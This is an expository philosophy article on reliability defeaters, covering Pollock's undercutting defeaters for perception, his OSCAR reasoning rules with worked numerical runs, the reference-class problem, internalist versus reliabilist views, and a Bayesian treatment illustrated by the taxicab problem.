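# Reliability defeaters: when evidence that perception is unreliable undercuts what it tells us

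## Appearances, reasons and the evidence that defeats them

A reliability defeater is evidence that a way of reaching conclusions works less well than usual in the current situation. The term comes from the American philosopher John Pollock. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, discuss the idea mostly in connection with perception.

A visitor walks into a storeroom, sees a ball that looks red, and reasonably concludes that it is red. Then the storekeeper tells her that the lamps in the room give only red light, which makes white things look red. The ball still looks the same, but she can no longer conclude from its look that it is red, at least until she sees it in ordinary light.

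### The look, the belief and the news about the lamps

The ball's looking red to the visitor is different from her believing that it is red. Pollock, in *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, uses "percept" for the last state in perception that is not yet a belief. A percept's content is whatever it gives the perceiver a reason to believe. The content of the visitor's percept is that the ball is red, and having that percept means having an experience as if the ball were red. She still has the percept after the storekeeper's remark, though she may stop believing that the ball is red.

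Pollock also holds that she reasons from the percept itself, not from a belief such as "this looks red to me". People looking around a room usually form beliefs about balls and tables, and must shift their attention to form beliefs about their own experiences. Some philosophers object that people can reason only from one belief to another. Pollock regards that as a quibble about words, since people can assess the step from percept to belief much as they assess any other inference.

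The percept is a defeasible reason, which means that it supports the conclusion but can lose its force when the perceiver learns more. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the case of a white wall that looks grey in dim light. Such reasoning differs from deduction in that a person can rationally give up the conclusion while keeping all the premises. The visitor, for example, still grants that the ball looks red when she stops believing that it is.

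A defeater is anything that takes away a reason's force, and Pollock divides defeaters into two kinds. If the storekeeper had said "that ball is white, I painted it myself", he would have given her a rebutting defeater, a reason to think her conclusion false. His remark about the lamps is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that in this situation the ball's looking red does not indicate that it is red. Pollock (1994) uses the same red light in *Justification and Defeat* and points out that learning about it "is not a reason for thinking that x is not red".

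Hearing about the lamps lowers the visitor's confidence that the ball is red, but it gives her no evidence about the ball's colour. Someone out in the corridor who has never seen the ball would learn something about its colour from hearing that the storekeeper painted it white, but nothing from hearing about the lamps, since they would be on whatever colour the ball was. The news about the lamps matters only to someone who is relying on how the ball looks, and it leaves her with the reasons she had before she looked. If the ball came out of a box labelled "red balls", the label still supports her belief as well as it did before.

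The same structure appears in testimony. In another of Pollock's examples, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark removes the listener's reason for believing Herbert, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert may be right by accident. A single remark can also both undercut the evidence for a belief and give a reason to think the belief false, as McGrath (2021) notes in *Undercutting Defeat*. One example would be "White things look red in here, and white things are all I keep."

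McGrath also counts a reduction in support as defeat, so a faint pink tint in the lamps might leave the visitor with a weaker reason instead of none. Pollock's general definition does not obviously allow for such partial defeat, because it says that something is a defeater when the original reason, combined with that defeater, is no longer a reason at all. Simion lists this omission among the definition's limitations in *Defeat*. The criticism seems fair to the definition, but less fair to Pollock's rules for perception, which let a percept keep a reduced strength.

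A reliability defeater is an undercutting defeater consisting of evidence that an inference is less reliable than usual in the present type of circumstances. A type of circumstances is a general description, such as "the light is red". Pollock thought that reliability defeaters were the only obvious undercutting defeaters for perception, and that they apply to defeasible reasons of every kind.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the word "defeasibility" into the philosophy of law in 1948, and Roderick Chisholm brought it into epistemology in 1957. Chisholm held that a person who is "appeared to redly" may presume that something red is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example of how this presumption can be defeated, in which the person discovers that all the surrounding light is red. In work from around 1970, Pollock noticed that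 such a discovery defeats the presumption without counting against the conclusion that something red is there. Theories that recognised only rebutting defeaters, which do count against the conclusion, did not cover this kind of defeat. McGrath describes the distinction as now part of the received wisdom, with the details still in dispute.

### Bad light, news of bad light, and false news

The lamps may be red, the visitor may have evidence that they are red, or she may have been told falsely that they are red. These situations are easy to confuse, but whether she has a defeater depends on the differences between them.

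Suppose a visitor happens to look at a red ball in a room where, unknown to her, the lamps are red. Her inference from look to colour is unreliable there. Sudduth's *Defeaters* explains that some philosophers count the mere fact about the light as a defeater, while others count only the believer's own mental states, and that the two groups are usually asking about different things. The mere fact threatens knowledge. In Alvin Goldman's well-known example, Henry drives through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. His belief that it is a barn is true and seems justified, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it. The visitor is in much the same position, because her belief is justified and true but perhaps too lucky to be knowledge.

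Once the storekeeper speaks up, her justification is at stake as well, since she now has evidence that her inference is unreliable.

Now suppose the lamps are ordinary and the storekeeper is joking. The visitor's eyes are working well and the ball is red. She still has evidence that its look is a poor guide, and if she has no reason to doubt him, she loses the same justification as she would if his report were true. Sudduth discusses a parallel case, due to Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, in which a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library, but there is no twin, and she is a compulsive liar. It is natural to hold that the witness still knows that Tom did it if she says this out of his hearing, but if she says it to him, he loses his justification until he learns that she is a liar. Learning this gives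 him a defeater-defeater, which restores his original reason, just as the storekeeper's admitting the joke would restore the visitor's.

So whether the visitor has a reliability defeater depends on the visitor's evidence about the lamps, not on whether they are red. The visitor has one even if the storekeeper was joking that the lamps are red, but doesn't if they are red and nobody has said so.

It is not always clear what evidence a person has. Simion describes a scientist, Bill, who stops listening whenever women talk about science and so never takes in a colleague's conclusive evidence that his experiment was flawed. Simion holds that Bill's belief has still lost its justification, because defeaters are facts that a person is in a position to know and that lower the probability of the belief on that person's evidence. On this view, a large sign on the storeroom door might defeat the visitor's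 belief even if she walked past without reading it. Simion also distinguishes losing a justification from losing a belief, since a visitor who hears about the lamps and stubbornly goes on believing has lost only the justification.

### Two measures of how good a look is

"Unreliable" can mean two things here, as an example shows. Suppose the storeroom holds 100 balls, 20 red and 80 white. Under the red lamps, all 100 look red. Under white lamps, the 20 red balls look red, and so do two of the white ones because of smudges or haste.

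| | Red lamps | White lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls that look red | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| White balls that look red | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Hit rate | 100% | 100% |
| Predictive accuracy | 20% | 91% |

The hit rate is how often the percept occurs when its content is true, which here is the proportion of red balls that look red. Predictive accuracy is how often the content is true when the percept occurs, or the proportion of red-looking balls that are red. Someone who tested the visitor's eyes by showing her only red balls would find them faultless under either set of lamps. But the visitor needs the predictive accuracy, because she has a ball that looks red and wants to know its colour. Pollock's rule also uses predictive accuracy.

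Medicine has the same pair under other names. Doctors call the hit rate of a test its sensitivity and the predictive accuracy of a positive result its positive predictive value. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, work through a set of liver scans. The scan picked up 231 of the 258 patients who really had an abnormality, a sensitivity of about 0.90. Of the 263 patients whose scans looked abnormal, the same 231 had the abnormality, a predictive value of 0.88. The two numbers are close only because three quarters of the patients had something wrong with them. If a quarter of them had, the same scan would have had a predictive value of 0.45. Altman and Bland give the general formula, where the specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test clears and the prevalence is the share of people who have the condition:

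predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For the balls under red lamps the sensitivity is 1, the specificity 0 and the prevalence 0.2, and the formula returns 0.2.

People often confuse the two measures, a mistake psychologists call the inverse fallacy. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems that asked for a predictive value. Between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem. They give the example of a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The share of its positive results that are correct is 2.0% when 5 in 10,000 people are infected and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

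Predictive accuracy depends on the stock of balls as well as on the lamps. Suppose 95 red balls and 5 white ones are under red lamps. They all look red, and the predictive accuracy is 95%, but looking red is no evidence that a ball is red, because anyone could get the same 95% from the stock list without looking. Altman and Bland's likelihood ratio shows this. It divides how often a positive result occurs among people with a condition by how often it occurs among people without it. For looking red under red lamps, the ratio is exactly 1, whatever the stock. In the original storeroom, if only 20% of the balls that look red are red, then the visitor's ball is probably not red. That is a rebutting defeater, but it comes from the 80 white balls in the stock, and the lamps add nothing to it.

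### One ball, several classes

The visitor has to apply a frequency in a group to one member of it to get from "20% of the balls that look red in here are red" to "the probability that this ball is red is 0.2". Philosophers call this step direct inference and the group the reference class. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives an everyday example in which 5% of dogs have fleas, so the probability that Flint, the neighbour's dog, has fleas is 0.05. Insurers and weather forecasters routinely reason this way.

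But Flint is also a small dog, a dachshund and a brown dog, and fleas may be more common in some of these groups than in others. Wallmann gives the example of Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man. Smokers make up 27.3% of Austrian men and 35.7% of Austrian men his age. Each frequency, taken alone, gives a different probability that Roland smokes.

The visitor's ball raises the same problem. It belongs to the class of things that have looked red to people in this storeroom, of which 20% were red. It also belongs to the class of things that have looked red to her. Suppose that class has 10,000 members, nearly all seen in decent light, and 9,700 of them were red. Her percept is close to useless by the first figure but excellent by the second. Neither class contains the other, since other people have looked at things in the storeroom and she has looked at things elsewhere. Combining them into the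 class of things that have looked red to her in this storeroom doesn't help, because she has only just walked in. The ball is the only member of that class, so she would already have to know whether it is red to know the frequency of red in the class.

This is the reference-class problem. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* explains that a proposition can be classified in various ways and that its probability can change with the classification. Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of this problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, although philosophers have usually seen it as a difficulty for frequency interpretations. In the storeroom, it seems obvious that the visitor should use the figure for the room, and there are rules meant to explain why. The choice is harder when the light is red, the ball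 is far away and the visitor is tired, and she has a separate figure for each condition.

To get these figures, someone must have taken the balls out into daylight and counted the red ones, trusting that their eyes were reliable there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* sets out the general worry that there seems to be no way to get evidence that perception is reliable without relying on other perceptions. Using eyesight in one room to check eyesight in another seems harmless enough. It is less clear what an agent could do if it had evidence that its eyesight was unreliable everywhere, or if it could never leave the storeroom.

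Philosophers also disagree about why the figure should change what a visitor may believe, even when it is right and she came by it honestly. Pollock thinks it is enough that the figure bears on the connection between the look and the colour. Scott Sturgeon, whose objections McGrath examines, thinks the figure undercuts her belief only if she also has a view about what that belief rests on. Reliabilists, who explain justification by the reliability of the process that produced a belief, have trouble with the case of the joking storekeeper, because the visitor's eyesight was reliable throughout.

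## Pollock's account: a defeasible rule and its reliability defeater

Pollock gave the most exact version of his account in 1998, as four rules that a computer program could follow. The program, OSCAR, was meant to reason for an artificial agent that has to find its way around a changing world. He thought the designer of such an agent faces essentially the same problem as a philosopher who asks how people know about their surroundings, and would probably do best to copy people. So the rules are also a theory of human reasoning, and he tested them by checking whether they gave the intuitively correct answer in particular cases. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, credit him with one of the first formal systems that reach conclusions by setting arguments against one another.

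### From the percept to the ball

The first rule, PERCEPTION, covers the visitor's inference when she walks into the storeroom. Under this rule, having a percept with content P at time t gives an agent a defeasible reason to believe that P is true at t.

The reasoning starts from the percept itself. Pollock also considered a design in which percepts automatically produce beliefs and reasoning starts from those. But the agent would not have inferred these beliefs from anything, so it could not correct them by finding fault with an inference. Since looks can mislead, the beliefs would have to be about the agent's own experience ("this looks red to me"), and the agent would need another step to form a belief about the ball's colour. Pollock thinks such an agent is possible, but that the extra beliefs would mostly be a waste of effort.

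The rule mentions a time because things change. Suppose a ball looks red at noon and blue at one o'clock. Under the rule, the agent can believe that the ball was red at noon and blue at one. Without the times, the two percepts would support contradictory conclusions, and each would defeat the other.

### Putting a number on a reason

Some reasons are better than others, and Pollock expresses this by giving each reason a strength between 0 and 1. He sets the scale by comparison with the statistical syllogism, which is the inference from "this is a B, and Bs are probably As" to "this is an A". A probability of 0.5 favours neither side, so it corresponds to a strength of 0, and a probability of 1 corresponds to a strength of 1. In between, the conversion is a straight line:

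strength = 2 × (probability − 0.5)

probability = 0.5 × (strength + 1)

The visitor who was right about 9,700 of the 10,000 things that have looked red to her has a predictive accuracy of 0.97, which converts to a strength of 0.94. In OSCAR, the rule PERCEPTION has a strength of 0.98, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. Pollock admits that he chose this number arbitrarily. In principle, it should roughly match how reliable the agent's perception is in its normal circumstances.

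Although strengths convert to probabilities, they do not combine like them. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, describes an engineer who works out the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements, each with a 0.99 probability of being correct. The probability that all 100 are correct is only about 0.37, yet the engineer does not hesitate to use them together. Pollock concludes that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link, which is its weakest premise or inference. The example is not decisive, because engineers also build in safety margins, partly because some of their measurements will be off. But the weakest-link principle explains the numbers that OSCAR produces.

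### The defeater and the discount

The other three rules deal with evidence that perception is unreliable. In the table, r is the strength of PERCEPTION, R and A are types of circumstances, and "accuracy in R" means the probability that P is true, given that the agent has a percept with content P and is in R. Both R and A must be projectible, a condition explained below.

| Rule | What the agent has reason to believe | Effect |
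|---|---|---|
| PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY | R holds at t, and accuracy in R is at most s, where s < 0.5(r + 1) | Undercuts PERCEPTION |
| DISCOUNTED-PERCEPTION | The same, with s also above 0.5 | The percept becomes a defeasible reason of strength 2(s − 0.5) to believe P |
| PERCEPTUAL-UNRELIABILITY | A holds at t, and accuracy in A is at most s\*, where s\* < s | Defeats the discounted inference |

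The reliability defeater is PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY. It applies when accuracy in the present circumstances falls below the level the agent normally takes for granted, which for OSCAR is 0.99. The agent then has a reason to believe that the look "does not guarantee" the colour, which Pollock writes with the symbol ⊗, as in "(the ball looks red) ⊗ (the ball is red)". He calls the defeater conclusive because nothing further can block the step from the two facts about R to the failure of the inference, though the agent may still find out that it was wrong about one of those facts. Scott Sturgeon objects that neither fact concerns what the agent takes its own belief to rest on.

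On its own, the defeater would discard too much evidence. In one of Pollock's runs of the program, an object called Fred looks red in red light, and the program is given an upper bound of 0.8 on accuracy in red light. With only the first two rules, the inference from the look is fully defeated, and the program reaches no conclusion about Fred's colour. But a look that is right 80% of the time is still some evidence, so DISCOUNTED-PERCEPTION restores a weaker inference, here with a strength of 0.6. The strength decreases smoothly as s falls, and when s reaches 0.5 the percept gives no support.

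In the storeroom with 80 white balls and red lamps, accuracy is 0.2. PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY applies and DISCOUNTED-PERCEPTION doesn't, so the visitor's percept gives her no reason to believe the ball is red. If she knows the figure, she also has the rebutting defeater from the 80 white balls, and the statistical syllogism gives this defeater a strength of 0.6.

### Fred, the glasses and the light

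In a longer run, the program uses all four rules to work out whether Fred is red at cycle 10 of its clock. It counts an answer as good enough only if the answer's support is at least 0.5. It starts with the information that accuracy is at most 0.8 when the agent is wearing red-tinted glasses and at most 0.7 in red light, and receives the rest gradually.

| Cycle | New information | Support for "Fred is red" | Corresponding probability |
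|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fred looks red | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 15 | The agent was wearing red-tinted glasses at cycle 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 30 | The surroundings were in red light at cycle 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 | The surroundings were not in red light at cycle 8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

At cycle 10 the program applies PERCEPTION and answers that Fred is red. The information about the glasses undercuts that inference, and DISCOUNTED-PERCEPTION replaces it with one of strength 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. The information about the light also undercuts the original inference and leads to a replacement of strength 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4, and PERCEPTUAL-UNRELIABILITY removes the stronger inference based on the glasses. Since 0.4 is below the required 0.5, the program withdraws its answer. When it receives the information that the light was off by cycle 8, the defeater based on the light fails, the inference based on the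 glasses is restored, and the program again answers that Fred is red.

The last step is a defeater-defeater, like the storekeeper's admission that he was joking. It does not restore the original 0.98, because the agent still has reason to think it is wearing the glasses.

### How the program finds the relevant circumstances

An agent that tried to make sure a percept was trustworthy could go on checking forever, because the light might be red or blue, there might be fog, or somebody might have tinted the window. Pollock did not want OSCAR to investigate every type of circumstance that could make a percept unreliable, or to work out the reliability of perception given everything it knew. OSCAR therefore never sets out to establish that the light is red. It uses PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY only when it already has a figure for how reliable perception is in red light and some reason to believe that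 the light is red.

People seem to work in much the same way. The visitor doesn't inspect the lamps before she believes the ball is red. Until somebody mentions the lamps, she has no defeater, even if she knows that red lamps make things look red.

This arrangement left a problem about time. In the run above, the program finds that the agent was wearing glasses at cycle 1, but the defeater requires that it was wearing them at cycle 10. OSCAR's TEMPORAL-PROJECTION rule can infer that a fact still holds, but only if the later fact bears on a question the program is already working on. Without that restriction, the program would carry every fact forward to every later moment. Pollock solved the problem by treating the earlier fact as a "clue". Finding that the agent wore glasses at cycle 1 makes the program check whether it was still wearing them at cycle 10, and it can then use TEMPORAL-PROJECTION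 to infer that it was. The clue directs the search but is not a premise of the defeater.

The longer ago something was true, the weaker the reason to think that it still is. Let ρ be the probability that a fact which holds at one cycle also holds at the next. If the cycles are independent, the probability that it holds n cycles later is ½(2ρ − 1)ⁿ + ½, which converts to a strength of (2ρ − 1)ⁿ. With Pollock's value of 0.999 for ρ, the light being on at cycle 1 is a reason of strength about 0.982 to think it is on at cycle 10, while the light being off at cycle 8 is a reason of strength about 0.996 to think it is off at cycle 10. The more recent report outweighs the earlier one, which is why Fred's support goes back up to 0.6.

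Pollock argues that an agent could not learn from experience that things tend to stay as they are. To check whether a chair keeps its colour, the agent has to recognise the same chair later, and it does that partly by the chair's colour, shape and place. If a chair and a desk swapped all of these while nobody was looking, the agent would mistake one for the other. An agent can learn from experience that some properties last longer than others, but only if it already presumes that most of them last.

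Carrying facts forward can also bring back an old conclusion. In a second example, from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, Fred first looks red. Then someone called Merrill says that the agent is now wearing blue-tinted glasses, and after that Fred looks blue. Normally the program would conclude from the later percept that Fred had changed colour. Here Merrill's remark, though not evidence about Fred's colour, undercuts the later percept, so the program goes on believing that Fred is red.

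### Which circumstances may count

All three rules about unreliability require the circumstance to be projectible. Pollock shows why with a person born in the first second of the twentieth century. Wearing rose-coloured glasses affects colour vision, but being born in that second does not. The person meets the condition "was born in that second or is wearing rose-coloured glasses" without wearing any glasses.

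Some invented numbers show the trouble this causes. Suppose things have looked red to people in rose-coloured glasses a million times, and 300,000 of those things were red. Suppose also that things have looked red 100 times to people who were born in that second and weren't wearing such glasses, and 99 of those things were red. The combined condition then covers 1,000,100 cases, and the thing was red in 300,099 of them, or about 30%. If the combined condition could stand in for R, this person would have a reliability defeater for every red-looking thing, although people like him are right 99% of the time.

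Everyone was born in some particular second, so anyone could form a similar condition from the second of their own birth and a pair of coloured glasses. Without some restriction, such conditions would defeat every judgement of colour.

Pollock therefore rules out arbitrary "or" conditions. Nelson Goodman had shown in 1955 that reasoning from samples needs a restriction of this kind, and Pollock finds that temporal projection needs one too. If Fred was red this morning, it was true this morning that Fred was red or the shop was on fire. An agent that assumed this "or" statement still held, and then saw that Fred was no longer red, could conclude that the shop was on fire.

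But Pollock had no theory of which conditions are projectible. He says that the term is more "the label for a problem" than a solution. OSCAR uses a crude test, which accepts any simple statement, the negation of one, or several of these joined by "and". Pollock calls this test simplistic. It excludes "the light is red or orange", which looks like a good reason to distrust apparent colours. It also depends on vocabulary. If somebody coined the word "rosy" for people who were born in that second or are wearing rose-coloured glasses, "I am rosy" would be a simple statement and the program would accept it. Pollock later proposed further rules for odd classes.

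### Where the rules give doubtful answers

DISCOUNTED-PERCEPTION has a more basic fault. In the Fred run, the program is told only that accuracy with the glasses is *at most* 0.8. The true figure might be 0.8 or 0.1, but the rule gives "Fred is red" a strength of 0.6 either way. An agent can therefore gain support by knowing less. If it knows only that accuracy is at most 0.95, its percept has a strength of 0.9, but if it has narrowed the same figure down to at most 0.6, the strength is 0.2. The statistical syllogism, as Pollock states it in 2001, instead requires a probability of *at least* some value. That seems right, since only a lower limit ensures that the conclusion is likely to be true.

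Pollock ties the percept's strength of 0.98 to the circumstances in which the agent normally operates, and the agent now has reason to think that it is not in them. If the 0.98 applied everywhere, one could reply that the percept has this strength before the agent knows any statistics, so the evidence about the glasses merely limits the support that the percept already provides.

The rule also works best when the agent knows the exact figure, which is when it is least needed. If the agent knows that exactly 80% of the things that look red through the glasses are red, and notices that Fred looks red, it can get the same strength of 0.6 from the statistical syllogism. DISCOUNTED-PERCEPTION changes the result mainly when the agent has only an upper limit. An obvious repair is to calculate the strength from the lower end of a range. Someone who estimates the figure by counting a sample of balls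 gets a margin of error on both sides, and if the range is 0.7 to 0.8, the cautious strength is 0.4.

Another worry is that the rules may mishandle cases where several things are wrong at once. With the glasses on and the red light shining, they allow only the weakest inference, the one based on the light, so they treat the combination as exactly as bad as the light alone. But the combination might well be worse, or it might be better, for example if the light were bluish and the glasses yellowish, so that each roughly corrected the other.

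Pollock deals with the second possibility in a footnote. If the agent knows that perception is more reliable in the combined circumstances than in either alone, it can use the combined figure in a statistical syllogism, without any special rule about perception. Suppose accuracy is 0.7 in the bluish light, 0.8 with the yellowish glasses and 0.95 with both. The rules for perception give a strength of 0.4, but the statistical syllogism gives 0.9, and neither defeater for perception applies to it. If the combined figure is lower than the separate ones, the agent can use it directly, because "the light is red and I am wearing red-tinted glasses" is a projectible condition. So the rules work as long as the agent knows the combined figure, which it often won't.

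Pollock didn't simply calculate that figure from the separate ones because the way they combine seems to vary from case to case. In a parallel case, he asks whether two witnesses who both report that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated are better than one. They are if people in their community speak independently, but they are worse than one if people there back each other up only when they are lying, so we have to find out which kind of community it is. Similarly, the combined effect of light and glasses seems to depend on the particular tints, which we also have to find out. In a later paper, *OSCAR*, Pollock did propose a formula for provisionally estimating a combined figure from the separate ones.

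The rules also run into trouble when the agent is unsure about the light. When Pollock wrote them, he held that a defeater has no effect unless it is at least as strong as the inference it attacks. In the Fred run, the fact about the glasses is nine cycles old when Fred looks red, so its strength is 0.982, just enough to defeat an inference of strength 0.98. If it had been eleven cycles old, its strength would have been about 0.978, and the inference from Fred's looking red would have kept its full strength. Likewise, the rule would let a visitor who trusted the storekeeper slightly less than her own eyes ignore what he told her about the lamps.

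By 2001 Pollock had changed his mind about this because of some lottery examples. Suppose ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If there are nine other tickets, each with a chance of about one in nine, it is safe to conclude that ticket 1 will lose. If there are 9,999 other tickets, each with a chance of about one in ten thousand, that conclusion seems much less secure, though ticket 1 has the same chance as before. The larger lottery provides a better argument that ticket 1 will win, because all the other tickets will probably lose and some ticket has to win. This argument is still weaker than the argument that ticket 1 will lose, so a weaker argument must be able to reduce support for a conclusion without destroying it. On the new view, an uncertain report about the lamps would reduce the support for the visitor's belief by an amount that depends on how well supported the report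 is.

This is a clear improvement, but it does not settle the arithmetic. The 2001 paper uses a scale of strength with no upper limit, so the figures from the Fred run do not carry over directly. In the later paper Pollock writes that he is "not confident" that OSCAR handles differences in strength correctly. In the Fred run, support falls, falls again and then partly recovers, and this sequence is more convincing than the exact values.

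### Reliability as something the agent believes

In all four rules, unreliability matters only through what the agent has reason to believe about it. Many epistemologists instead think reliability is a condition of justification, whether or not the believer knows anything about it. Pollock (1984), in *Reliability and Justified Belief*, describes the feeling behind their view: if a way of forming beliefs is to produce justified ones, "surely it must be reliable". Pollock rejected this view. As an internalist, he thought justification depends only on the believer's own beliefs, experiences, memories and similar states.

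The two views differ on the storeroom case. If the lamps are red and nobody has told the visitor, her belief is unjustified if justification requires reliability in the present light, but justified under Pollock's rules. If the storekeeper tells her as a joke that the lamps are red, she meets the reliability condition but loses her justification under Pollock's rules.

Pollock also had doubts about the opposite kind of case, where someone is reliable but has no reasons. One example, which he had heard attributed to Roderick Firth, is a boy with a knack for picking winners. Some philosophers say that the boy knows who will win without being justified in believing it. Pollock was inclined to say that the boy only knows *how* to pick the winner, much as a cyclist knows how to stay upright without being able to explain how.

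Pollock's main argument was that no notion of reliability can do what his opponents need. It starts from the reference-class problem, which he and Joseph Cruz illustrate in the chapter *Externalism* with a racehorse, Blindsight. The horse wins a fifth of its races, but only one in a hundred when injured. The visitor's two figures, 97% in general and 20% in the storeroom, differ in the same way. If the description of her situation also includes the fact that this ball is red, the figure is 100%.

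So one has to say which facts count. If they all do, the colour of the ball is among them, and the probability that her belief is true is 1 if the ball is red and 0 if it isn't. A belief would then be justified exactly when it was true, which is absurd. *Reliability, Reasons, and Belief Contexts* (1988) presents this as a problem for any reliability theory of justified belief or of knowledge.

If we instead count only the facts that the visitor is justified in believing, we get sensible figures for her of 97% before the storekeeper speaks and 20% afterwards. But a theory meant to explain what justification is would be circular if it used justified belief to decide which facts count.

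The circle is not a problem for Pollock's own rules, because they specify what an agent should infer from things it already has reason to believe, which can include "the light is red". They don't define justification. This is also why he cared so much about undercutting defeaters, which give reliability a role in justification without making it a condition. In 1984 he complained that epistemologists had "almost universally overlooked" them.

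The argument is strong against anyone who wants every fact to count, but weaker against someone who picks an intermediate description, such as "judging colour by eye in red light", which mentions the lamps and leaves out the colour of the ball. *Externalism* itself uses the dilemma against theories based on the probability of the particular belief, and it distinguishes these from reliabilism, which is based on how often a general process gets things right. Reliabilists still need a principle for choosing the description, but so does Pollock, because his defeater works only with projectible circumstances and he could not say which those are. His need is less pressing because he has to choose only among circumstances the agent already has evidence about.

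Reliability also comes back into Pollock's account through his claim that in a well-designed agent the strength of each inference will track its reliability. An agent built with a strength of 0.98 for PERCEPTION, and then put in a world where looks are wrong half the time, has been badly designed. By the rules, its beliefs about colour are still justified until it finds out that looks are unreliable. An internalist can accept that, but then has to explain what makes PERCEPTION a good rule, if not that looks are usually right. *Externalism* concedes that internalists have mostly described how people reason, without explaining why those ways of reasoning are correct.

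## The Bayesian account: the percept as an instrument reading

Pollock's account leaves it unclear why the fact that something looks red should count at all in favour of its being red. Bayesians answer that things look red more often when they are red than when they aren't, so looking red makes a thing more likely to be red. On this view, neither perception nor its defeaters need a special rule.

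A Bayesian describes a person's opinions as credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. When the person learns something, she should conditionalize, meaning that her new credence in any claim should equal her old credence in it given what she has learned.

### A wall and a formula

Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, describes a woman who has a credence of 0.5 that the wall in the next room is red. She goes in, the wall looks red, and her credence rises. Then someone tells her that her colour vision is faulty and that in these circumstances she has only a 0.5 chance of judging correctly whether a wall is red. Her credence should go back to about 0.5.

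Schoenfield gets this result by treating how the wall looks as a reading on an instrument. The woman learns "the wall looks red to me" much as she might learn "the thermometer reads 20", and the effect on her credence depends on how accurate she thinks the instrument is. Before she goes in, she has a high credence that the wall is red given that it looks red, and a credence of 0.5 that it is red given that it looks red and her vision is no better than chance. Her credence that the wall is red therefore rises when she conditionalizes on its looking red, and falls to 0.5 when she then conditionalizes on the news that her vision is no better than chance. She would have ended with the same credence if she had heard the news first.

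Suppose the instrument can read only "red" or "not red" and is equally accurate either way. It reads "red" for a fraction r of red walls and "not red" for the same fraction r of other walls. Let p be the woman's credence that the wall is red before she looks. The probability that the wall is red and the reading is "red" is p × r. The probability that the wall is some other colour and the reading is "red" anyway is (1 − p) × (1 − r). There is no other way to get that reading, so by Bayes' theorem:

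credence after the reading = (p × r) / [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)]

This is Altman and Bland's formula for the predictive value of a medical test, with r as both the sensitivity and the specificity. It gives these credences that the wall is red, once it has looked red:

| Accuracy of her vision (r) | Starting credence 0.5 | Starting credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
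| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

When r is 0.5, the formula returns p. A woman who was 80% confident before she looked, perhaps because a friend had described the room, returns to 80% rather than dropping to 50%. Learning that her eyes are unreliable removes the support she gained by looking but not the support from her friend's description, as an undercutting defeater should.

With an accuracy of 0.3, her vision is wrong more often than right, so the wall's looking red is evidence that it is not red. The woman who started at 0.8 still thinks it is probably red, but she is less sure than before she looked. Even learning that her vision is this inaccurate would not change her confidence about the wall's color if she had not looked at it.

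Under the storeroom's red lamps, looks are more accurate for some colors than for others, but their likelihood ratio is 1, so the visitor's credence again returns to its starting point.

Strictly, p should be the credence of someone who has heard the defeater but hasn't seen the wall. This usually equals her original credence, but p is close to 0 if the defeater also rebuts, as when the storekeeper adds that he keeps only white things. The same formula therefore covers both undercutting and rebutting defeat.

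News about eyesight is often less definite. Suppose the woman starts at 0.5 and her vision is normally 90% accurate, but an optician tells her that there is a 40% chance that it is currently no better than chance. If her eyes are working, the red look should take her to 0.9, and if they aren't, it should leave her at 0.5. Her credence should be the weighted average:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

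The average is this simple only because she started at 0.5, which makes a red look equally likely whether or not her eyes are working. If she had started at 0.8, she would have had a red look 74% of the time with working eyes and 50% of the time with faulty ones. The red look would then be some evidence that her eyes are working, and the chance that they aren't would fall from 40% to 31%. Her credence in red would be 0.92 instead of the 0.90 that the original weights give.

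Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson and James Pryor, dislike treating perception as an instrument in this way. Schoenfield suggests that they consider testimony instead, where the model is less controversial. She doubts for other reasons that the model fits a hypoxic pilot, because the pilot's reasoning is in question rather than the pilot's eyesight.

### The taxicab problem

A problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous shows how much depends on p. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and when the court tests her in similar light, she identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

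With p at 0.15 and r at 0.8, the formula gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%, though the most common answer is 80%. If the witness saw 100 typical cabs, she would call 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so 12 of her 29 reports of blue would be right. Her reports of green would be right 96% of the time, even though she identifies both colors equally well under the same conditions.

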